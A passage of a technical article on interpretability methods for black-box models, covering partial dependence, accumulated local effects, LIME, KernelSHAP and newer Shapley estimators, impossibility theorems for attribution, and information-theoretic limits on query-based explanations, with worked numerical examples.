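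The division can also make H large for features that don't interact. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, computed H for a model trained on data with a known interaction between x₁ and x₂. H failed to identify that pair and was highest for x₈ with x₉ and x₇ with x₁₀, none of which appear in the true function. Inglis and colleagues found a likely reason in a similar simulation with a random forest. The surface for two noise features is almost flat, so the denominator is close to zero and small fluctuations in the numerator produce a large H. When they left out the denominator, most of the spurious interactions disappeared.

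Some of these values may be correct in a strict sense, because H describes the fitted model, and a random forest can pick up a faint interaction between two noise features from its training data. To judge whether an interaction reflects the world, Friedman and Popescu create artificial datasets from a version of the model without interactions, retrain on each and see what values of H arise by chance. This requires the training procedure, so someone who can only query a finished black box can't do it.

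Even without the denominator, the measure can mislead when features are correlated. Inglis and colleagues made two features correlate at about 0.92 and measured a moderate interaction between them that the true function didn't contain. In their cancer example, one of the eight pairs they selected had a flat surface.

### Inputs that do not occur

Correlated features would cause a separate problem for partial dependence even if features did not interact in the world the model was trained on. Overwriting one correlated feature produces inputs such as two-metre people who weigh less than 50 kilograms, and the model has had no data from which to learn a sensible output for them.

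Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, shows how a partial dependence curve can be distorted when two features are nearly equal in all 200 rows. The true outcome is x₁ + x₂², with no interaction. Apley fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves and drew the partial dependence curve for x₁. At x₁ = 0.2, the curve averages the tree's outputs over values of x₂ from 0 to 1, although x₂ is close to 0.2 in every row where x₁ is. The tree's outputs were far too high where there was no data, which made the curve far too high as well.

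An accurate model can still produce a misleading partial dependence curve. In a second experiment, Apley added noise to the outcome and trained neural networks on 50 simulated datasets. The networks predicted the outcome about as well as the noise allowed, yet many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. More background rows would not have helped, because they would have fallen on the same narrow diagonal and produced more of the same unrealistic combinations.

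These curves are accurate averages of what the models return, which may be what an engineer wants when studying how a model behaves on strange inputs. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes impossible inputs, such as a six-year-old who is 193 centimetres tall, from inputs that make sense but were absent from the training data, and considers the absent ones the more important problem. A correctly specified linear model can extrapolate to them, whereas a random forest has no basis for predicting there.

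Averaging only over rows whose own value of x₁ is close to the value on the curve is a flawed remedy, because it mixes the effects of the two features. In Apley's example, rows with a high x₁ also have a high x₂, so the curve for x₁ would rise partly because of x₂².

Accumulated local effects (ALE), Apley's alternative, avoid both problems by averaging changes in the output. The analyst divides the range of the feature into intervals that hold equal numbers of rows. Each row is queried only at the two ends of the interval it already lies in, with its other features unchanged. The analyst averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right:

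$$\widehat{ALE}_j(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\, x_j^{(i)} \in I_k} \left[f(z_k, x_{\setminus j}^{(i)}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{\setminus j}^{(i)})\right] - c$$

Here $I_k$ is the interval from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$, $n_k$ is the number of rows in it, *k*(*v*) is the interval that contains *v*, and *c* shifts the curve so that its average is zero. In Apley's example, x₂² appears in both outputs, so subtracting them cancels it and leaves $z_k - z_{k-1}$, the correct effect of x₁. The ALE curves were close to the true effects in all 50 neural network runs.

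ALE also needs fewer queries. A curve takes two per row, however many intervals there are, while partial dependence takes one per row for every grid point. With 50 grid points per feature, partial dependence needs 25 times as many queries for a curve (50 per row against 2) and 625 times as many for a surface (2,500 per row against 4).

ALE curves do not show the interactions either. For x₂ in the example model, each difference is 3x₃ times the width of the interval, and since x₃ averages zero, the ALE curve is as flat as the partial dependence curve. When features are both correlated and interacting, the two methods give different curves, and it is not obvious which to prefer. Grömping compares them for the model 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂. The partial dependence of x₂ is a straight line with slope 0.5 whatever the correlation. The ALE curve is the same line if the features are uncorrelated,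 but it bends downwards at a correlation of −0.9 and upwards at 0.9. So the ALE curve of a fixed model changes with the data. Apley calls the choice between the two largely academic, because with strong interactions nobody should interpret either curve without the corresponding surface.

Correlation can make it unclear what counts as an interaction. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, consider two yes-or-no features that are never both "yes". Only three inputs occur, so a constant plus two main effects can match any three outputs. A model may contain a product of the two features, but the product doesn't change the output on any input that occurs.

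### Many models are nearly additive

The example model has an interaction three times as strong as its main effects, and some evidence suggests that real models are rarely like that. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network and a tree-based model on each of six standard datasets and tried to rebuild the outputs from low-order effects. Main effects alone reproduced 94% of the neural network's variance and 91% of the tree model's on census data, and 89% and 86% on a superconductivity dataset with 81 features. Where they included pairwise interactions, as for bike rentals and electrical grid stability, the figures were between 85% and 99%.

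Some of the 12% missing for the ordinary neural network on California house prices may come from the estimation rather than from interactions. Ferrere and colleagues also applied their method to models that are additive by design, for which main effects should reproduce everything. On the same data, the main effects reproduced only 94%.

The share of a model's output that main effects reproduce depends heavily on the task. In their work on categorical features, Ferrere and colleagues found that it was practically all for classifying mushrooms, where smell is decisive, 54% for handwritten digits, 45% for the board game Connect-4, 36% for the computer game Dota 2, and 0.3% for poker hands. A single card gives almost no information about whether a hand contains a pair or a flush, so a model that has learned poker has to consist of interactions. Its partial dependence curves would be nearly flat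 at any sample size.

An analyst can find out where a given model stands with a modest number of extra queries. Take rows that played no part in drawing the curves, add up the centred curves and the mean output for each row, and compare the totals with what the model returns:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left(f(x^{(i)}) - PD_\emptyset - \sum_j \left[PD_j(x_j^{(i)}) - PD_\emptyset\right]\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(f(x^{(i)}) - PD_\emptyset\right)^2}$$

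For the example model the result is 0.25. Once the curves exist, the check takes one query per row. The software package *midr* (2025) uses the same idea to fit the explanation itself. It fits main effects, with or without pairwise interactions, to minimize the "uninterpreted variation ratio", the share of the model's variation that those effects fail to reproduce. If the share is small, the curves and surfaces are a fair account of the model over those rows.

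An interaction that accounts for a small share of the variance can still matter a great deal to a few people. Suppose the main effects give a risk score a variance of 100, and the model adds 20 points for the 1% of patients who take two particular drugs together. That interaction contributes about 4 to the variance. Curves that missed it completely would still reproduce 96% of the variance, but they would be 20 points too low for each of those patients.

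## What do more samples add to the explanation of one prediction?

For a patient whose two drugs together add 20 points of risk, an instance explanation should describe the prediction better than an average curve does. LIME and KernelSHAP both produce instance explanations by altering the patient's record many times, querying the model on each version and fitting a linear surrogate to the outputs. But they alter and weight the records differently, so their numbers mean different things.

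### LIME step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It relies on the idea that a complicated model is close to linear around a single input, much as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight. The method has four steps:

1. Create altered copies of the input, known as neighbours. For a table of numbers, LIME draws new values at random. For an image, it divides the picture into regions and paints over a random selection of them.
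2. Query the black box on every neighbour.
3. Give each neighbour a weight that falls with its distance from the original input.
4. Fit a linear surrogate that uses only a few features, choosing the coefficients with the smallest weighted squared error.

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, write the last two steps as

$$\min_{g} \sum_{z} \pi(z)\left(f(z) - g(z)\right)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x, z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

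Here *x* is the input to explain, *z* a neighbour, *g* the surrogate and *D* a distance. The bandwidth σ sets the scope of the explanation, since only the nearest neighbours count when σ is small. By default the surrogate uses at most six features, and its coefficients are the attributions.

### Noise and misfit in a small box

At the point (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the example model *f* = x₁ + 3x₂x₃ returns 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. To keep the arithmetic simple, replace LIME's gradual weighting with a box that extends a distance *h* either side of the point in every feature. Neighbours come evenly from inside the box and all have the same weight. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are a neighbour's distances from the point, its output is

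$$f = 1.25 + u_1 + 1.5\,u_2 + 1.5\,u_3 + 3\,u_2u_3$$

The first four terms are already a linear function. The last term is uncorrelated with u₁, u₂ and u₃, so a linear surrogate cannot reproduce any of it, and the best possible surrogate consists of the first four terms. Each distance has a variance of *h*²/3. The linear part therefore has a variance of (1 + 2.25 + 2.25) × *h*²/3 ≈ 1.83*h*², and the interaction has a variance of 9 × (*h*²/3)² = *h*⁴. The surrogate reproduces this share of the variance in the box:

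$$R^2 = \frac{1.83\,h^2}{1.83\,h^2 + h^4} = \frac{1.83}{1.83 + h^2}$$

That is about 99% at *h* = 0.1 and 88% at *h* = 0.5. A single linear surrogate for the whole domain reproduces 25%, the same as the three partial dependence curves together, so narrowing the scope removes most of the misfit.

In practice, the analyst estimates the coefficients from a finite number of queries, *N*. The interaction term then behaves like noise, because each sample of neighbours contains different values of u₂u₃ and so produces a slightly different fitted surrogate. The standard error of the coefficient for x₂ is about 2.3*h*/√*N*.

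| Scope | Variance reproduced | Typical misfit | Standard error for x₂, 100 queries | Standard error for x₂, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box with *h* = 0.1 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.0023 |
| Box with *h* = 0.5 | 88% | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| Whole domain | 25% | 1 | 0.23 | 0.023 |

A hundred times as many queries cut the standard error to a tenth and leave the misfit where it was.

The noise in this example comes entirely from the misfit between the linear explanation and the model, because the model always returns the same output for the same input. If the model were exactly linear over the chosen scope, almost any four queries would determine all four coefficients, and another four would give the same answer. Coefficients that change a lot between runs are therefore a sign that the model isn't close to linear over that scope, as well as that the sample was small.

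### When repeated runs disagree

Gruber, in *LIME and Sampling*, found the same pattern on real data after explaining each prediction of Boston house prices 100 times, sampling new neighbours each time. The coefficients varied far less when the black box was a linear regression than when it was a decision tree. In a test on a model shaped like a sine wave, two runs with the same settings produced completely different lines. More neighbours made the runs agree, although a straight line still couldn't follow the wave. A wider neighbourhood also made them agree, but the lines no longer described the model near the chosen point. Across Gruber's experiments, the variation between runs fell steadily as the number of neighbours grew and had no clear relation to the number of features.

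In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested LIME on synthetic data for which they knew which features mattered. A decision tree used three of the eight features to split the inputs into six regions, and in each region a different rule, based on three features, determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data, picked a point in each region, ran LIME 100 times on each point and recorded the top three features from each run. These features varied from run to run, and in several regions they tended to be the ones that separated the regions rather than the ones that determined the label within the region.

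More queries would not have fixed that second fault. LIME drew its neighbours from such a wide area that it described the model's overall structure, and drawing more neighbours would have made it pick the same unhelpful features more consistently. When Zhang and colleagues made the neighbourhood ten times narrower for one of the points, LIME found the three features that mattered there.

Zhang and colleagues also present a case where LIME was stable. They trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and ran LIME 50 times on each of two people with high scores. It kept selecting the same five features, among them race, age and the number of earlier offences. They consider these explanations trustworthy because they were consistent across runs and across the two people, but consistency shows only that the explanations are precise,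 not that they are faithful to the model.

### When the neighbourhood is too small

LIME can fail completely in a tiny neighbourhood, even if narrowing the neighbourhood reduces both misfit and noise. Gaudel and colleagues used LIME to explain a random forest that classifies wines. It produced an ordinary set of attributions at the default bandwidth of 0.75, but every attribution was zero at 0.1.

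LIME creates its neighbours before it applies the bandwidth. Suppose an analyst draws 5,000 neighbours from the whole domain of the example model and then keeps those within *h* of the point (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). At *h* = 0.5, about 625 remain. At *h* = 0.1, about five remain, barely enough to fit four coefficients, and at *h* = 0.05 there will often be none. LIME's weights fade gradually instead of cutting off, but with a small *h* nearly all the weight still ends up on the original input, and a constant can fit that single point perfectly.

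With images, extra queries can't help at a bandwidth of 0.1, because LIME either keeps a region or paints over it, so even the closest possible neighbour differs by one whole region. If that difference counts as a distance of 1, the neighbour's weight is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Gaudel and colleagues' remedy, s-LIME, draws the neighbours at the chosen scale from the start and weights them equally, like the box above. For images, it partly fades regions instead of painting over them. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the coefficients approach the model's gradient (its slope with respect to each feature), which is (1, 1.5, 1.5) in the example. On measurements of starlight over time, s-LIME's surrogates accounted for 87% of the variance in a deep network's outputs at the best bandwidth, against 44% for LIME. For a small neural network trained on the COMPAS data, the figures were 79% and 31%.

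For a random forest on the same data, both methods reached only 30%. Tree-based models are made of flat steps, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a very small neighbourhood again gives attributions of zero. If the neighbourhood straddles a step, shrinking it changes the attribution but doesn't improve the fit. For example, if a model of one feature jumps from 0 to 1 exactly at the input being explained, the best straight line through an interval of half-width *h* has a slope of 0.75/*h* and reproduces 75% of the variance, whatever *h* is. Reducing the half-width from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the slope from 1.5 to 7.5.

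So the right width depends on the model and can also depend on the input. For three inputs to one deep network, Gaudel and colleagues found that the best widths were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. They recommend choosing the width that gives the highest R². In their tests, this was also the width at which the surrogate best identified the features the model used.

### KernelSHAP step by step

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, estimates Shapley values and needs no bandwidth. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised these values in 1953 to divide a group's joint winnings among its players. In KernelSHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and the model's average output.

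A coalition *S* is a set of features that keep the values of the row to explain. Its value, *v*(*S*), is the partial dependence of those features at that row's values, which KernelSHAP estimates by filling in the other features from background rows. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which *v* changes when the feature joins a coalition:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\left[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\right]$$

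The fraction is the share of all orderings of the *d* features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in the example model, x₁ adds 0.5 no matter when it joins. Feature x₂ adds nothing if it joins before x₃, because x₃ still averages zero, and adds 0.75 if it joins after x₃. Each case occurs in half the orderings, so x₂ gets 0.375, and by symmetry so does x₃. The attributions (0.5, 0.375, 0.375) add up to 1.25, the difference between the prediction and the average output of zero.

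KernelSHAP obtains these numbers by fitting a surrogate. It samples coalitions, computes *v* for each and fits a linear function in which every feature is either 1 (present) or 0 (absent). The surrogate has to match *v* exactly when no features or all features are present. The other coalitions get a weight that depends on their size *s*:

$$w_s = \frac{1}{s\,(d-s)\binom{d}{s}}$$

With three features, each of the six intermediate coalitions has a weight of 1/6. With 20 features, a coalition of one feature has almost 50,000 times the weight of a coalition of ten. A coalition of one feature, which replaces 19 of the row's 20 values, has the same weight as a coalition of 19, which replaces only one. LIME would give the row with 19 replaced values far less weight.

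Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, build on a theorem from 1988 by which the coefficients of the best-fitting surrogate are exactly the Shapley values. The surrogate itself can still fit badly:

| Features present | Average output | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.375 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0.375 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.5 | 0.875 |
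| x₁ and x₃ | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| all three | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Half of the surrogate's outputs are too high by 0.375. More queries can't reduce this error, because the surrogate already uses the exact Shapley values, computed from every coalition and the whole population. The error arises because the surrogate divides an interaction between two features as if each feature had a separate effect.

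Sampling noise comes from the choice of background rows and, when there are too many coalitions to try, from the choice of coalitions. In the example, trying all eight coalitions with 100 background rows takes 701 queries, because the full coalition leaves nothing to fill in and needs only one query. The attribution for x₂ then has a standard error of about 0.08, which falls to 0.008 with 10,000 rows.

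### Sampling fewer coalitions

With 20 features there are more than a million coalitions, so KernelSHAP has to work from a sample. The sample is much more informative if, for each coalition drawn, the analyst also evaluates its complement, which contains all the other features. In the table above, the surrogate is 0.375 too high both for x₂ alone and for its complement, x₁ and x₃ together, so subtracting one value from the other cancels the error.

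Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this difference is all that matters, since Shapley values depend only on how *v* differs between each coalition and its complement. If a model has no interactions among three or more features, the following formula gives the exact value:

$$\phi_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none}) + v(\{j\}) - v(\text{all but } j)\right]$$

For x₂, the shortcut gives ½ × (1.25 − 0 + 0 − 0.5) = 0.375. With it, a model with 20 features would need 42 coalitions instead of a million. But the shortcut is wrong in general when more than two features interact. For the model x₁x₂x₃, it gives each feature half of the product, though the correct share is a third.

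To deal with such interactions, recent estimators fit a more flexible surrogate, then compute Shapley values from it. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression, which makes the estimates more accurate. Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP keeps only the terms that can affect the differences between complementary coalitions. They compared it with ten other estimators, evaluating about 100 coalitions per feature. On health survey data with 79 features, OddSHAP's mean squared error was about one-sixtieth that of permutation sampling, which adds features in random orders and averages the changes. Permutation sampling would therefore need roughly 60 times as many coalitions to match OddSHAP's accuracy.

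A flexible surrogate can also introduce an error that more sampling will not remove. KernelSHAP's linear surrogate has the right coefficients even though it fits badly. This isn't guaranteed for a tree-based surrogate, and Fumagalli and colleagues note that its Shapley values may never converge to the model's. The RegressionMSR estimator corrects for this by also sampling the difference between the surrogate and the model. On crime data with 101 features, the correction cut the mean squared error from 5.3 to 0.56, and OddSHAP reached 0.13.

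Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, go further by choosing the coalitions one pair at a time. Their surrogate estimates its own uncertainty, and they choose next the pair they expect to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. They tested the method on 15 explanation tasks with 13 to 111 features. On average across the 14 tasks that allowed the full range of sample sizes, the method had the lowest error at every size from 256 to 8,192 coalitions, and it sometimes needed only about half as many as OddSHAP. Choosing the pairs takes up to a quarter of an hour for 8,192 coalitions on the larger tasks, so the method is worth using when evaluating a coalition takes a tenth of a second or more. Simpler estimators did better on a few small tasks, and Rundel and colleagues don't know why.

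The number of coalitions an analyst needs grows much more slowly than the number of possible coalitions. For one version of KernelSHAP, *Adalina* (2026) gives an upper bound proportional to *n* log *n*/ε², where *n* is the number of features and ε the permitted error. Going from 20 features to 40 multiplies this bound by about 2.5, while the number of possible coalitions grows a millionfold. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) likewise finds that *n* times a power of log *n* is enough.

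An analyst also needs to know how precise a particular set of attributions is. *Verified SHAP* (2026) points out that a single run of an estimator such as KernelSHAP does not show its variance. Repeating KernelSHAP 100 times to measure the variance took between two and six minutes on three datasets. The method in *Verified SHAP* instead computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the Shapley values, but only for neural networks. For black boxes in general, the method in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) never draws the same coalition twice, so an analyst can estimate the variance with survey statisticians' methods for finite populations.

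### The same attributions, opposite slopes

If the example moves from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, −0.5, −0.5), the product of x₂ and x₃ is still 0.25, so the output is still 1.25. Every coalition also has the same average output as before, so the exact Shapley values are again (0.5, 0.375, 0.375).

Raising x₂ by 0.1 raises the output from 1.25 to 1.40 at the first point but lowers it from 1.25 to 1.10 at the second. Someone who reads the positive attribution as "more of x₂ means a higher output" will therefore be wrong at the second point. If the output is a risk score and x₂ is a drug dose, this mistake could be dangerous. More queries can't prevent it, because the attributions already contain no sampling error.

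A LIME-style surrogate fitted in a small box does distinguish the points, with coefficients of (1, 1.5, 1.5) at the first and (1, −1.5, −1.5) at the second. But at the first point it ranks x₂ and x₃ above x₁, while the Shapley values rank x₁ highest. Analysts often see such contradictions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sampling noise may cause part of that disagreement, but the coefficients and Shapley values in the example are exact.

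### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this kind of ambiguity into a general result. Whereas the example compares one model at two inputs, they compare different models at the same input. Their main theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete, so its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output.
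- The method is linear, so if a model is a sum of simpler functions, its attributions are sums too.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich. Knowing how a model behaves near the input leaves open how it bends elsewhere.

SHAP is complete and linear, and so is Integrated Gradients, which adds up a neural network's slopes along a path between two inputs. Neural networks easily meet the third condition.

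A one-feature example shows how the assumptions work together. Let *x* be uniform between −1 and 1. Model A returns *x*. Model B returns 1 + 3*x* when *x* is negative and 1 − *x* otherwise. Both models return 0.5 at *x* = 0.5, and both average zero over the domain, so any method that satisfies completeness must give *x* an attribution of 0.5 in both cases. But near that input, the output increases with *x* in model A and decreases in model B. The richness assumption guarantees that models like B are available, and linearity extends the ambiguity to models with more features.

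Suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to say whether the output rises or falls with the feature near the input. For any rule they use, the success rates on the worst-case rising model and the worst-case falling model add up to at most 100%, a total that a coin toss also reaches. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem extends to practical tasks, such as advising a person on what to change to get a different decision.

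The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that attributions are usually uninformative. It also depends heavily on the richness assumption. If the analyst knows that a model is linear, each attribution is the coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its average, so dividing by that distance gives the coefficient. Molnar makes a related point in the essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, where SHAP values for an additive model, plotted over many rows, trace the model's curves. Molnar concedes that interactions make the values harder to interpret.

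The theorem does not rely on strange models. Model B has only two straight pieces, and the example model is simpler still. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contrasts the complicated functions that Bilodeau and colleagues assume with its own impossibility result, in which attributions fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features.

### A different question

Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* accepts the theorem and concludes that a Shapley value measures how much a feature's current value contributed to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction over the background data. It is not a slope, so a positive Shapley value does not mean that increasing the feature would increase the prediction.

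Changing the background data therefore changes the question that the explanation answers. Molnar explains why a model gives a certain penguin a low probability of being female. The length of its bill contributes most when the penguin is compared with all penguins, but its body weight contributes most when it is compared with penguins of its own species. In the example model, replacing the whole population with the single reference row (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) changes the attributions at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) from (0.5, 0.375, 0.375) to (0, 0, 1.5), because only x₃ differs between the two rows. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method involves such choices, and that researchers should report them alongside the results.

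This reply defends Shapley values as answers to "why is this prediction higher than average?" but concedes that they are the wrong tool for "what would happen if x₂ went up?" Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering the second question by defining the task precisely and querying the model directly. Two queries, one at the current value of x₂ and one at the proposed value, answer it for any particular change. Molnar suggests pairing Shapley values with ICE curves, which in the example slope upwards at the first point and downwards at the second.

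Attributions for many rows can also show an interaction that attributions for a single row don't. At any input to the example model, the Shapley value of x₂ is 1.5x₂x₃. When these values are plotted against x₂ for a few hundred rows, the points fan out as the ICE curves do, and colouring them by x₃ shows that the spread comes from x₃. An analyst who wants to understand x₂ would learn more by spreading the queries over those rows than by using them all to make one row's attribution more precise.

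## Why can a more detailed explanation be less reliable?

When LIME or KernelSHAP explains an image, the features are the parts of the picture that each query shows or hides. The analyst can choose 60 large regions or 10,000 single pixels. If the number of queries stays the same, using more features makes the scores less precise, until the map of scores is mostly noise.

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) argue in *The Query Channel* that a mathematical limit makes this loss unavoidable, however the outputs are analysed. They use the theory of sending messages over a noisy line. The correct explanation is the message, and each query gives the analyst a little information about it.

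### Entropy and capacity

Suppose an analyst wants to find which five of 60 regions influence a prediction, knowing that exactly five do. There are 5,461,512 possibilities. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves that number, so 23 questions are enough. If the possibilities are equally likely, the entropy of the answer is the base-2 logarithm of their number, which is 22.4 bits here.

With too few questions, the chance of success falls quickly. Eighteen questions can distinguish at most 262,144 cases, so an analyst who then has to guess is right at most 5% of the time, and each question removed halves that limit. Karakaya and Ercetin's main theorem extends this result to noisy queries. If an explanation requires more bits per query than a query can supply, the probability of error approaches 1 exponentially as the number of queries and the entropy grow together.

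The most information that one query can supply is its capacity. For a linear model with normally distributed noise, a query supplies at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{noise variance}}\right)$$

bits. The signal variance measures how much the noise-free output differs between the possible explanations. If it is three times the noise variance, a query supplies at most one bit.

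### Two lower bounds

Dividing entropy by capacity gives the smallest number of queries that could be enough. Let *d* be the number of features, *k* the number that matter, *C* the capacity and *L* the number of levels that each score can take. Then the number of queries *N* must satisfy

$$N > \frac{d}{C}\log_2 L \quad \text{to score every feature}, \qquad N > \frac{k}{C}\log_2\frac{d}{k} \quad \text{to name the } k \text{ that matter.}$$

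With a capacity of one bit and 16 levels per score, the bounds are:

| Task | 60 regions | 10,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Score every feature | 240 | 40,000 |
| Name the five that matter | 18 | 55 |
| Name the twelfth of the image that matters | 18 | 2,990 |

The number of relevant features, *k*, usually grows when an image is divided more finely, so a finer explanation needs more samples than it would if *k* stayed at five. A face that fills five of 60 regions fills about 833 of 10,000 pixels. Wang, Wainwright and Ramchandran (2008) showed in *Information-theoretic limits on sparse signal recovery* that if *k* grows in proportion to *d*, the total number of features, the number of noisy measurements must too.

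Karakaya and Ercetin associate the first bound with KernelSHAP and the second with LIME. For images, however, LIME by default fits a score for every region and then displays the five highest, as Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) explain in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* Displaying only five scores doesn't reduce the number that the regression has to estimate.

The entropy also depends on which explanations the analyst considers possible. Under the second bound, 833 scattered pixels are as likely as 833 pixels that form a face. An exact count of the possible sets of 833 pixels gives an entropy of about 4,130 bits. If the analyst knows that the relevant pixels form a rectangle on a 100-by-100 grid, there are only 25.5 million candidates, and the entropy falls to 24.6 bits. Prior knowledge about shape can therefore make a fine resolution practical.

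Both bounds also require a perfect answer, so naming four of the five regions correctly counts as failure. Reeves and Gastpar (2010), in *Approximate Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, instead studied how many features the best possible method gets wrong. If the noise and the number of measurements per feature stay fixed, this method gets a constant fraction wrong, however large the problem. An explanation can therefore be useful even when exact recovery is impossible.

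### The experiments

Karakaya and Ercetin first tested exact recovery with *d* = 12 and *k* = 2. In each trial, they picked two features at random, drew their scores from a normal distribution and generated outputs from a linear model with a little noise. Each query kept or hid every feature at random. They then gave the same outputs to three methods:

- The optimal method tries all 66 pairs of features, fits each pair by least squares and keeps the pair with the smallest error.
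- Lasso, a regression with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero, picks the two largest that remain.
- Ordinary least squares scores all 12 features and picks the two largest.

The optimal method abruptly began to succeed near the point where the estimated information from the queries reached the entropy of six bits. Lasso needed more queries, and least squares needed the most. When there are enough queries for the optimal method but too few for the usual regressions, the outputs already contain the answer, so a better method would help without any more queries. But trying every combination is rarely practical, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five pixels from 10,000.

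The second experiment uses a photograph of an astronaut. The black box adds up the brightness inside a rectangle over the face and adds random noise, so a correct explanation highlights only the face. With 800 queries, an explanation with about 60 regions did this, while one with about 10,000 pixels failed to locate the face.

Karakaya and Ercetin then fixed the number of queries at 300, increased the number of regions and measured the correlation between the estimated scores and the correct ones. The correlation stayed high while there were well under 150 regions, dropped rapidly as the number passed 150 and approached 300, and eventually fell towards zero.

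Ordinary regression arithmetic would produce much the same curve. The experiment estimates the scores with ridge regression, a variant of least squares, and 300 queries can't determine more than 300 scores without further assumptions. The trouble starts earlier because of the noise. For plain least squares, with each region hidden half the time and noise of standard deviation σ, the standard error of a score is roughly

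$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N-d}}$$

Going from 60 regions to 240 reduces *N* − *d* from 240 to 60, which doubles the standard error. Each region is also a quarter of the size, so its brightness adds about a quarter as much to the output. The ratio of a typical score to its standard error therefore falls to about an eighth of what it was. This explains why the regression fails, but it doesn't show that every other method would fail at the same resolution.

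A further test on the same photograph supports the theory more directly. As the number of regions grew, the entropy rose while the estimated information from a fixed number of queries stayed roughly constant. Lasso's correlation with the correct scores dropped sharply once the entropy exceeded that estimate. Here too, the black box was linear with added noise, as the theory assumes.

### Without noise

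A trained network normally returns the same output for the same image. With no noise, the capacity formula divides by zero, so the capacity is unlimited and both lower bounds vanish.

If the model is also exactly linear in the regions, *d* + 1 queries are enough to find every score, one with everything hidden and one for each region shown alone. That is 61 queries for 60 regions and 10,001 for 10,000 pixels. If the astronaut model had returned its sums without noise, 300 queries could have given exact scores for 299 regions, which is close to the resolution where the measured correlation was falling sharply.

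A weaker limit does apply to deterministic models, because computers return numbers with finite precision. A 32-bit output carries at most 32 bits of information, so 800 queries provide at most 25,600 bits. Giving each of 10,000 pixels one of 16 levels takes 40,000 bits, so if every combination of levels is possible, no method can reliably find the right one from 800 queries. Identifying which 833 pixels make up a face takes only about 4,130 bits, so this limit doesn't rule it out.

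### Treating misfit as noise

Real networks are not linear in the regions, so a linear fit leaves some error. Karakaya and Ercetin treat this error as normally distributed noise with the same variance, which lets them apply their theory to deterministic models. They say that this gives "a worst-case lower bound on capacity".

Normal noise leaves less capacity than any other independent noise of the same variance, a classical result that *Worst-Case Additive Noise in Wireless Networks* (Shomorony and Avestimehr, 2012) extends to whole networks. Replacing the true noise with normal noise can therefore show that an explanation is feasible, but not that it is impossible, because that would require an upper bound on capacity. If the capacity is one bit per query with normal noise, the true capacity could be two bits, and a task that seemed to need at least 18 queries might need only nine.

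The same query always produces the same misfit, and the misfits of different queries come from the same interactions, so an analyst can model misfit instead of treating it as independent noise. If regions interact only in pairs, pairing each coalition with its complement cancels the misfit's effect on Shapley values. *Shapley Values: Paired-Sampling Approximations* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) proves that in that case 120 queries, two per region, give exact values for 60 regions if the analyst always hides a region in the same way. The paper also suggests checking whether different choices of coalitions give different values. If they do, the model must contain interactions among three or more features. *PolySHAP* shows that KernelSHAP with paired coalitions gives the same estimates as a regression that includes every pairwise interaction, so pairwise misfit causes no error even when higher-order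 interactions are present.

These exact methods still need a number of queries proportional to *d*. The first bound therefore scales correctly with *d* if you want a separate score for every region and know nothing else about the model, but the reason is the number of unknowns rather than the noise.

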